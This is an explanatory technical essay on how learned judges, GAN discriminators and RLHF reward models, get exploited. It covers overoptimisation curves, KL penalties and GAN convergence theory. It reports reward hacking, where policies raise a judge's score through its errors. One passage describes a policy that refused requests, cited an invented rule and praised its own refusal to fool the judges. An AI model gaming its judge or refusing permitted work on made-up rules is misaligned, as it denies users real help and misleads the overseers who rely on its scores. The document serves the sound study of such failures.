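# Co-adapting judges: what generative adversarial networks show about keeping a learned judge from being exploited

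## The two training loops: GANs and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both train one neural network using scores from another. GANs date from 2014 and generate synthetic data, mostly images. RLHF took its modern form in 2017, in work on video games and simulated robots, and later became a standard part of turning a raw language model into a chatbot. Nobody can write a formula for a realistic photograph or a helpful answer, so engineers train one network on examples to recognise them and another to raise the score that the first gives its output.

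A *learned judge* is a trained model whose score another model is trained to raise. In a GAN, the learned judge is the *discriminator*, which tells real data from generated data. In RLHF, it is the *reward model*, which predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also calls the reward model "a learned judge".

A learned judge is trained on a finite set of examples, and it makes mistakes. Training a model to raise the judge's score reinforces higher scores whether they come from better output or from those mistakes. *Exploitation* means raising the score through the judge's mistakes rather than by improving what the judge is meant to measure.

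In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to shrink the statistical distance between its images and real ones, measured inside Inception, an image-recognition network whose weights stayed fixed. Over 25,000 training steps, the Inception distance fell by 29.4 per cent, but the same kind of distance measured inside another network, CLIP, rose by 8.5 per cent. CLIP served as a *held-out judge*, one that the generator never trained against. Without the CLIP measurement, the results would have suggested only improvement. In a separate test, they left a finished generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern to lay over all its images. The pattern made the images visibly worse, yet the Inception-based score improved from 3.31 to 2.56 (lower is better).

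### The GAN loop

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers, called noise, into a sample such as an image. The discriminator takes a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample came from the real data. Training repeats one short cycle:

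1. Draw a batch of noise, run it through the generator to get fake samples, and draw a batch of real samples of the same size.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the real samples and falls on the fakes. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several such adjustments per cycle and used one, the cheapest choice.
3. Draw fresh noise and produce new fakes. Holding the discriminator fixed for the moment, adjust the generator so that the discriminator's output on these fakes rises.

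A single expression covers both adjustments. Write $G(z)$ for the sample that the generator makes from noise $z$, and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's output on a sample $x$:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first average is over real data and the second is over noise. The discriminator's updates increase the whole expression, moving its outputs towards 1 on real samples and 0 on fakes. The generator's updates decrease the expression, but they can change only the second term. Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term's slope is then nearly flat, so the generator learns very little from it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has a much steeper slope at that stage.

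Because the discriminator is differentiable, training can use the gradient of its score, which shows how a small change to each pixel of the generator's output would change that score. This makes learning efficient, but it can lead the generator to exploit the discriminator's errors as readily as to produce more realistic images.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters trying to pass fake currency, and the discriminator to the police trying to detect it. Competition drives both sides to improve until nobody can tell the fakes from the genuine notes. The comparison also shows why the alternation matters, because police who had studied only last year's forgeries would miss a new technique. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton course notes on deep learning, describes the innovation as replacing a fixed objective with a game between two players.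 Under idealised conditions the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that, in practice, training the generator too much without updating the discriminator can make the generator collapse onto a narrow range of samples.

GANs led image generation for several years but no longer do. In *Vision-centric generative AI models*, Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026) put two other families at the top of the benchmarks, diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, and autoregressive transformers, which build an image piece by piece. They say researchers have largely abandoned GANs, although GANs still suit devices with little memory or time because they generate an image in a single quick pass. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern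 Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) blamed part of the decline on a reputation for unstable training, but they built a simplified GAN that compared well with diffusion models on several standard datasets.

Adversarial training is also still used as a component of other systems. Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that it is used to compress slow diffusion models into versions that need only one step or a few. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a competitive one-step image generator. Its follow-up, *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), added a discriminator to the last stage of training for an existing diffusion-type model and cut the model's Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard error measure, from 8.26 to 3.63. The speech codec in *Voxtral TTS*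 (2026) and the image tokenizer in *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) compress raw data for use by larger models. Both are also trained alongside discriminators, and the tokenizer has eight of them.

### The RLHF loop

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and in RLHF it is usually a language model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots behaviours such as a backflip, which people recognise easily but struggle to specify. Their system ran three processes at once. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the reward model's predicted reward. The system also picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and a person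 marked the better clip in each pair. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy trained on its updated scores.

With language models, a person compares two answers to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a basic recipe with three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. This recipe is now part of a longer sequence that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

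People supply comparisons, but the policy needs a number for each answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, bridges the two. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

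If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead about 95 per cent. Engineers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$ averaged over the comparisons, which makes these predicted probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score has no meaning by itself. An answer may score far above everything in the training data only because it is unlike the answers people compared, so the comparisons did not constrain its score.

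Most RLHF systems therefore limit how far the policy can move. They subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage:

$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of the natural logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, taken over answers that the policy produces. If the policy gives an answer a hundred times as often as the reference model did, that logarithm is about 4.6. The penalty is largest for answers that the reference model would almost never have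 given.

The KL penalty corrects none of the reward model's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured its effect by replacing human raters with a larger *gold reward model*, whose scores served as the measure of true quality. True quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the run early would have done, though they warned that this finding might be sensitive to the training settings. They used *overoptimisation* to mean optimising a judge's score past the point where true quality starts to fall, and applied the term to both discriminators and reward models, provided that the judge stays fixed.

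### Frozen and co-adapting judges

A *frozen judge* is a learned judge that stays fixed while another model trains against it. In *co-adaptation*, the judge trains repeatedly on the current outputs of the model it scores. The GAN loop is co-adaptation by design, while the RLHF loop can use either approach. Christiano and colleagues kept updating their reward model, whereas the standard account in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes fitting the reward model once and then optimising the policy against it. An intermediate option is the *refresh*, one round of collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them.

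Much of the difference comes from how the labels are produced. The program training a GAN knows which samples came from the dataset and which came from the generator, so it can label them automatically and retrain the discriminator at every step using only computation. A reward model's labels come from people. Christiano and colleagues needed between half an hour and five hours of human time for each experiment with real raters, even though the clips were short and a contractor could compare them in a few seconds.

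The judges also estimate different things. A discriminator separates real data from the current generator's output, so the correct answer changes whenever the generator does, and even a perfect discriminator goes out of date if it isn't updated. A reward model estimates human preference, which doesn't change merely because the policy has. A perfect reward model would therefore never need updating, but actual ones do because they make errors on outputs that the earlier comparisons did not cover.

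### Exploitation, overfitting and plain inaccuracy

Exploitation resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert distinguishes the two by what the scores measure. In overfitting, the scores on training data and fresh data measure the same task but diverge. An exploiting policy may do just as well on fresh prompts as on old ones, because it really has become better at earning the judge's score, but that score no longer tracks what users value. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the reward. A test on new prompts with the same judge would catch overfitting but miss both of these, which only human raters or a held-out judge would catch. Overfitting and exploitation can be linked, since a reward model that has overfitted its own comparisons has more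 errors for a policy to exploit.

A judge can be exploitable even if its average accuracy is high. Suppose that two reward models each rank 95 per cent of answer pairs correctly. One makes its errors at random, between answers of nearly equal quality. The other makes all of its errors in favour of longer answers. Training against the first does little harm, but training against the second produces ever longer answers because its errors consistently reward length.

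*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out this point mathematically for policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest case it analyses, the upward push on an answer equals the answer's current probability times the margin by which its score exceeds the policy's average. The harm from an error therefore depends on the policy's current probabilities. If the judge wrongly scores an answer below the policy's starting average, the answer will generally not spread, and the error usually does no damage unless it hides the best answer. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives also has little effect for a limited time, but for the paper's guarantee to cover longer training, the answer must start out exponentially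 rarer. Errors that were harmless at first can therefore start to matter if training runs long enough.

These proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues found that accuracy measures weighted by harm usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. So even a good accuracy figure doesn't establish how well a reward model will hold up once a policy starts training against it.

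Retraining the judge on the policy's latest outputs seems a natural remedy for exploitation, because it adds labels for the kinds of output the policy now produces. Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting feedback during training prevented their policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Lambert, however, considers over-optimisation unavoidable whenever the reward comes from a learned model. A retrained judge is still a network fitted to a finite set of examples and still makes errors on other outputs, so retraining may only change which errors the policy exploits.

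## Why a frozen judge is exploited

If a GAN's discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps training against it, the generator has a fixed target. A little algebra shows that training toward this target does not lead the generator to reproduce the real data, however good the discriminator was when it stopped.

### The best response to a fixed discriminator

Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the generator produces output $x$. Its average score is

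$$\sum_x p(x)\,D(x)$$

With $D$ fixed, this sum is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from output A to output B changes the average by $0.01 \times (D(B) - D(A))$, no matter how often the generator already produces B. If B scores higher, each such move raises the average by the same amount until A has no probability left. The generator's *best response*, meaning its best choice when the other player's current choice is held fixed, therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. The actual GAN objectives average a logarithm of the score, but they are also linear in $p$ and give the same best response.

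A frozen discriminator might give 0.80 to a good cat image, 0.78 to a good dog image and 0.97 to a pattern unlike any training image. If the real data are half cats and half dogs, a generator that copies them averages 0.79. One that makes only the cat image averages 0.80, and one that makes only the pattern averages 0.97.

This example contains two failures. Without the pattern, the generator's best response is still to produce only the cat, because it scores 0.01 higher than the dog. The cat is an acceptable output and the discriminator is nearly right about both animals, but the generator has collapsed onto one of them. More accurate scores would not fix this, because a judge that scores outputs one at a time gives the hundredth identical cat the same 0.80 as the first. With the pattern available, the generator moves to an input that the discriminator scores incorrectly. Correcting that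 score would stop the generator from exploiting this input, but not others like it.

Several papers stated the best-response result before Barnett (2018) proved it in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*. The proof covers any continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded space, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The best generator sends every noise input to a top-scoring output, and if several outputs tie, it may use any of them. Barnett noted that because of these ties, even a perfectly trained discriminator no longer keeps the generator matching the real data once it is frozen. At the ideal solution of the GAN game, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so every output ties and a generator that always makes the same image does as well as one that reproduces the real data.

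*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) makes the same point through the order of optimisation. In the GAN formula, the discriminator's maximisation sits inside the generator's minimisation, so the generator has to do well against a judge that responds to every change. If the order is reversed, the generator optimises against a judge that can no longer respond, and its solution is to produce a single output. Alternating gradient steps do not clearly enforce either order, which is one proposed reason for mode collapse, the loss of whole kinds of sample, even in GANs whose discriminators keep learning.

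Goodfellow and colleagues used the name "the Helvetica scenario" for the collapse that follows when the generator trains too long without discriminator updates. The generator maps so many noise inputs to the same output that its samples lack the variety of the real data. In practice, a generator moves by small gradient steps and may settle on a nearby peak of the score instead of the highest one, but the score still doesn't reward it for keeping its variety.

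### Outputs that training never covered

The pattern's score of 0.97 needs an explanation, since the discriminator trained specifically to reject fakes. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof about the best discriminator supplies one. Each possible output $x$ contributes the following amount to the discriminator's objective, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real data and $p_g$ that of the generator's samples:

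$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

If neither the real data nor the generator ever produces $x$, both probabilities are zero, so the contribution is zero whatever the value of $D(x)$. The proof therefore does not require the discriminator to be defined there. This is harmless in the proof because nobody evaluates the discriminator at those points. But a neural network returns a number for every input. On inputs that training never covered, that number comes from weights fitted to other data, and it may be high or low.

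A discriminator that is still learning can correct such a score. Once the generator starts to produce the pattern, $p_g$ is above zero there, and the discriminator's next updates lower the score. If the discriminator is frozen, the score stays the same and the generator still has an incentive to produce the pattern.

The uncovered region is also enormous. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 grey pixels, out of about $10^{1888}$ possible images in that format. The best response is the image with the highest score anywhere in that space, so a judge may be right about almost every input it receives in ordinary use and still have a worthless best response.

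### Unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed how easily a search finds these high scores. The frozen judges were image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of several classes with a stated confidence. The search started from random images, altered them at random, and kept an altered image whenever the classifier gave it a higher confidence for any class than it had given any earlier image. This imitates natural selection over many generations, with the classifier's confidence as fitness.

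One classifier, trained on MNIST, misread fewer than 1 per cent of real digits. In under 50 generations, the search produced images that the classifier labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The images looked like television static to a person. A second method, in which a small network computes each pixel from its position, produced regular strokes and patterns that were just as unrecognisable and were labelled with equally high confidence.

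Nguyen and colleagues suspected that MNIST was too small, so they repeated the search on a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Altering pixels directly now worked less well. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes still reached 99 per cent or more. The pattern-building method remained effective, reaching a median of 88.11 per cent after only 5,000 generations, about as high as the classifier's confidence on natural photographs.

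Many of the patterns contained part of the object that the classifier reported. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A classifier only has to learn features that separate one class from the others, so an image with only those features can score highly. Repeating a feature often raised the classifier's confidence. Some images also fooled a second network with a different design, which suggests that networks trained on the same data share some errors.

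These classifiers had no class for "none of the above", so they could not reject static outright. A discriminator has a class for fakes, but it learned that class from the fakes of one generator at one stage of training. The search needed only the network's confidence scores, not its gradients. Reinforcement learning can also exploit a reward model using only its scores. Nguyen and colleagues later tested retraining with the fooling images added to the training data.

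### Overoptimisation curves for reward models

The 2022 study by Gao and colleagues measured the same effect in language models. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against one of these smaller models, kept frozen, and tracked how the gold model scored them.

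They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

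The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both curves, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The small reward model's own score kept rising even after quality began to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it also predicted the results at $n = 60{,}000$.

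They traced the two coefficients to different errors. Random noise in the scores makes true quality rise more slowly than the reward model predicts, but under their simple assumptions it never makes quality fall. They attributed the fall mostly to the policy producing answers outside the range the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps, and the policy would gradually make the same escape as in the three-output example.

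Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons brought a substantial improvement that repeating the same comparisons four times did not. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

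The 2022 experiments used GPT-3-era models and found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In a simplified model with normally distributed answer quality, they proved that no policy can improve on its starting point by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons provide no more information, and further movement can only exploit the judge's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit on $K$ by at most about 0.7.

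The tests of the rule used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish very steeply. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged model, so it remains unknown whether full reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

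*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-judge design with newer models and real policy training. Its judges were language models trained to copy the 0-to-9 scores of a much larger model. When the judges gave a score directly, every policy ended up exploiting its judge. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 while their gold score fell. Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, as in 2022, but did not prevent the fall.

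A policy can exploit even a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring. Liu and colleagues inspected about a hundred answers from one policy trained against such a judge. In all of them, the policy refused the request, cited an invented rule against it, and appended a note praising the refusal. This strategy also fooled the gold judge, so the gold score kept rising and the reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark scored by another model, GPT-4.1, the policy beat the baseline system about 90 per cent of the time.

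Gao and colleagues assumed that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and cautioned that their curves might break down for policies that could. A policy with 8 billion parameters can now do this. The result also shows a weakness in the gold-judge method. A gold judge is itself a frozen network, so a rising gold score may mean only that the exploit works on both judges. In this case, the smaller judge had trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, the policies exploited only the judge they trained against, and the gold judge's scores revealed the exploit.

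### Early stopping and the KL penalty

If quality rises before it falls, an engineer could stop training at the peak, or add a KL penalty that keeps the policy from going past it. On this view, a frozen judge is good enough and co-adaptation is unnecessary.

The penalty does change the mathematics. It adds a curved term to the linear objective, so the best response is no longer a single output. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the solution tilts the reference model towards high-reward answers:

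$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Applied to the cat, the dog and the pattern, with a reference model that makes the pattern once in a thousand attempts, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Output | Score | Reference model | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.02$ | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good cat | 0.80 | 49.95% | 54.7% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Good dog | 0.78 | 49.95% | 44.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
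| Pattern | 0.97 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 87.8% | 100% |

The stronger penalty prevents both failures by keeping the policy close to where it began. It would hold back an excellent new kind of image just as much if that image were equally rare and also scored 0.97. The formula contains only the score and the reference probability, so it cannot distinguish a discovery from an exploit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly objects that a tighter KL limit still leaves the policy maximising the wrong reward, only over a smaller set of policies.

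How well the KL penalty works depends on how rare the judge's very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if these errors are exponentially rare and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty raises true quality without bound. It also proves that if large errors are more common than that, a policy can raise its average reward as high as one likes by very occasionally giving an answer that the judge hugely overrates. The policy's KL divergence stays close to zero, and its true quality may be no better than before.

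The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked like the safer case. They searched directly for high-scoring nonsense, and the best they found was so improbable under the base model that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But the proof for the safer case assumes that a reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, and in real reward models they probably are related. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

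In direct comparisons, the penalty helped, but less than an alternative method. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies against frozen reward models and stopped every run early. For a policy with 3 billion parameters, the win rate against reference answers was 44.2 per cent without a penalty and 52.8 per cent with one. The penalty therefore improved on early stopping alone, contrary to the 2022 finding that the two have much the same effect. The alternative method, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, reached 59.2 per cent.

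In their experiments on school mathematics problems, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5 per cent accuracy. Training against a language-model judge reduced that to 1.9 per cent without the penalty and raised it to 55.5 per cent with it. When an automatic check of the answer replaced the judge, the same penalty gave 72.4 per cent. The penalty therefore prevented the collapse in accuracy, but still left the policy about 17 points below what it achieved with a more reliable reward. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not stop their policies from exploiting the judges.

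Early stopping is hard to time because the frozen judge's score keeps rising after actual answer quality has peaked. Finding the peak takes fresh human ratings or a held-out judge, and an engineer who collects fresh ratings could also use them to retrain the reward model. Stopping at the peak preserves the best result the frozen judge can support, but under Aouad and colleagues' rule, even a large increase in data improves that result only slightly. Their proof assumes that nobody uses information about answer quality to choose which answers to compare. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs breaks that assumption, so the limit may not apply.

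Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate what such refreshes would add. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Refreshing the judge thus gains $\beta d \log k$ over a single frozen judge. Four rounds add about $1.4\,\beta d$, and sixteen add twice that. The whole gain comes from reducing losses when the policy leaves the judge's training range, while losses from random noise do not change. Gao and colleagues expected the formula, which puts no limit on the score as rounds are added, to fail once the rounds became too short. They left testing its two assumptions to later experiments.

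## What retraining the discriminator achieves in theory

A GAN retrains its judge after nearly every generator update, so its theory describes the limiting case of frequent refreshes. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that in this limit, under ideal conditions, the generator neither collapses onto one acceptable output nor settles on a pattern that the judge overrates. Their proof first finds the best discriminator for a given generator, then finds the generator that does best when the discriminator always responds optimally.

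### The optimal discriminator

Suppose that the discriminator is flexible enough to set its output separately for every $x$. Each output's contribution to the objective, given earlier, is then greatest where its derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is zero. That gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 - D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

This is the probability that $x$ came from the real data, if the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated samples. An output nine times as common in the real data as in the generated samples scores 0.9, and one nine times as common in the generated samples as in the real data scores 0.1. An output that the generator produces but that never occurs in the real data scores 0, so the pattern in the earlier example would drop from 0.97 to 0.

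The score in this formula depends only on how common a picture is in the real data and in the generator's output, not on its quality. A flawless picture of a cat scores below one half if the generator makes too many like it, while a blurred picture scores above one half if such pictures are more common in the real data than in the generator's output. This makes the discriminator hard to exploit while it stays current, because repeating an output lowers that output's score, whereas a frozen judge would keep scoring it the same.

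*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes how the generator can use these scores. A high score means the generator produces too few samples in that region, and a low score means it produces too many. On this reading, the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary, because its estimate of the ratio of the two frequencies helps the generator improve. The estimate is correct only for the generator that the discriminator trained on.

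### What the generator then minimises

Substituting $D^*$ into the GAN objective leaves a cost that depends only on the generator:

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the real distribution and the generator's distribution to the average of the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, when they have no outputs in common. The loss therefore has a single minimum, $-\log 4$, which the generator reaches only by matching the real distribution exactly. When the objective includes the judge's retraining, dropping any part of the data raises the loss.

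### Small steps and full best responses

Consider real data that are half A and half B. The table gives the optimal discriminator's scores for several generators.

| Generator's share of A | Score for A | Score for B | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.216 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.102 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.021 |
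| 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.216 |

A generator that makes 90 per cent A can raise its average score by making more B. Suppose it moves ten percentage points towards the higher-scoring output in each round, and the discriminator retrains fully after each move. The generator's share of A falls from 90 to 80, 70, 60 and then 50 per cent. Both outputs then score 0.50, so changing the mix no longer raises the generator's average score.

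Now suppose the generator makes a full best response each round instead. B scores higher, so the generator switches to producing only B. The retrained discriminator gives B a score of 1/3 and A a score of 1, so the generator switches to producing only A. The scores then reverse, and the generator alternates between A and B forever. The discriminator is optimal after every retraining, yet the divergence stays at 0.216, more than twice its value at the start. Smaller jumps can also fail. For example, a generator that moves 60 percentage points a round alternates between 90 and 30 per cent A.

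With a fixed discriminator, the generator's loss is a straight line when plotted against the share of A in its output. If the discriminator is retrained at every point, the loss is a curve that bends upwards, with its minimum at 50 per cent. The line is tangent to the curve at the current generator, so a fixed discriminator gives the right direction for a very small step. Everywhere else the line lies below the curve, so a fixed discriminator makes a longer move look better than it is.

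When the generator produces A 90 per cent of the time, its cost is −1.18. Measured by the fixed discriminator, switching entirely to B would reduce the cost to −2.40, although no generator can get below −1.39 against an optimal discriminator. After retraining, the cost is −0.95, which is worse than before the switch. The protection therefore comes from the generator taking small steps against a discriminator that is always current. Fully retraining the discriminator is not enough if the generator moves too far between retrainings.

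### The premises of the theorem

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same convexity to prove that the generator converges to the real data. They assumed that both players have unlimited capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that the generator's updates are small and change the probabilities $p_g$ directly.

*GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (Huang and Zhang, 2022) supports the small-step account under ideal conditions. It analyzes training in the limit of infinitely small steps, where each generated sample moves continuously in the direction that increases the optimal discriminator's output, and the discriminator adjusts continuously as the samples move. If the density of the real data is above zero everywhere and meets some regularity conditions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generated and real distributions never increases along this path,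 and the generated distribution converges to the real one.

None of the three original premises holds for neural networks. Their capacity is finite, and the discriminator stops short of its optimum because training it to completion after every generator update would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, cause overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues instead updated the discriminator once per cycle and relied on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its optimum.

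The third premise fails because training changes the generator's weights, and changing one weight can alter many outputs at once. The training objective is convex in the probabilities but not in the weights, so the proof no longer applies. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that neural networks perform well in practice. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reported that no theoretical argument showed whether GANs with neural networks should converge, and that in practice they often oscillate.

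Huang and Zhang identified one way that using a network as the generator can cause trouble even if the discriminator gives the right direction. They showed that the usual GAN update is equivalent, apart from learning rates, to two steps. The first moves each generated sample a short distance along the ideal path. The second adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the squared distance between each output and its moved sample. Matching samples one by one is stricter than necessary, since only the overall distribution has to be right and it doesn't matter which noise input produces which image. They argued that this fitting alone can make a GAN diverge, and suggested comparing whole sets of samples instead.

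The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of real data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a bell-shaped distribution and a finite sample drawn from it is $\log 2$, its maximum, however large the sample. An unlimited discriminator trained on a finite set of photographs could accept exactly those photographs and reject every other image, including genuine new ones. The generator could then win only by copying the training set. With finite data, a useful discriminator therefore needs some restriction on its capacity.

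### What a discriminator of limited size can certify

Arora and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the *neural net distance*, which is suited to real discriminators. In its simplest form, it is the largest difference in average output that any discriminator of a given size can produce between two distributions. They proved that, with enough training examples, the distance measured on samples stays close to the distance between the full distributions. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of discriminator parameters, $p$. So if the generator wins against every discriminator of this size on the training data, it also wins on fresh data.

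That guarantee holds, but the generator can win without matching the real data. For example, it could produce only the images in a random sample of real ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about $p/\varepsilon^2$ images are enough to ensure that no discriminator with $p$ parameters can separate this generator from the full distribution by more than $\varepsilon$. This works because $p$ parameters can express only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, so a large enough random sample gives all of them nearly the same average output as the full distribution does.

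For a discriminator with one million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this simplified formula gives 100 million images. That much variety might satisfy most users, but Arora and colleagues pointed out that the number of separate peaks in a real distribution may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, in which case 100 million images could miss nearly all of them. Showing the discriminator more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its capacity. The theorem proves only that such generators exist, not that training produces them. In a follow-up study, Arora and Zhang found a lack of diversity in trained GANs.

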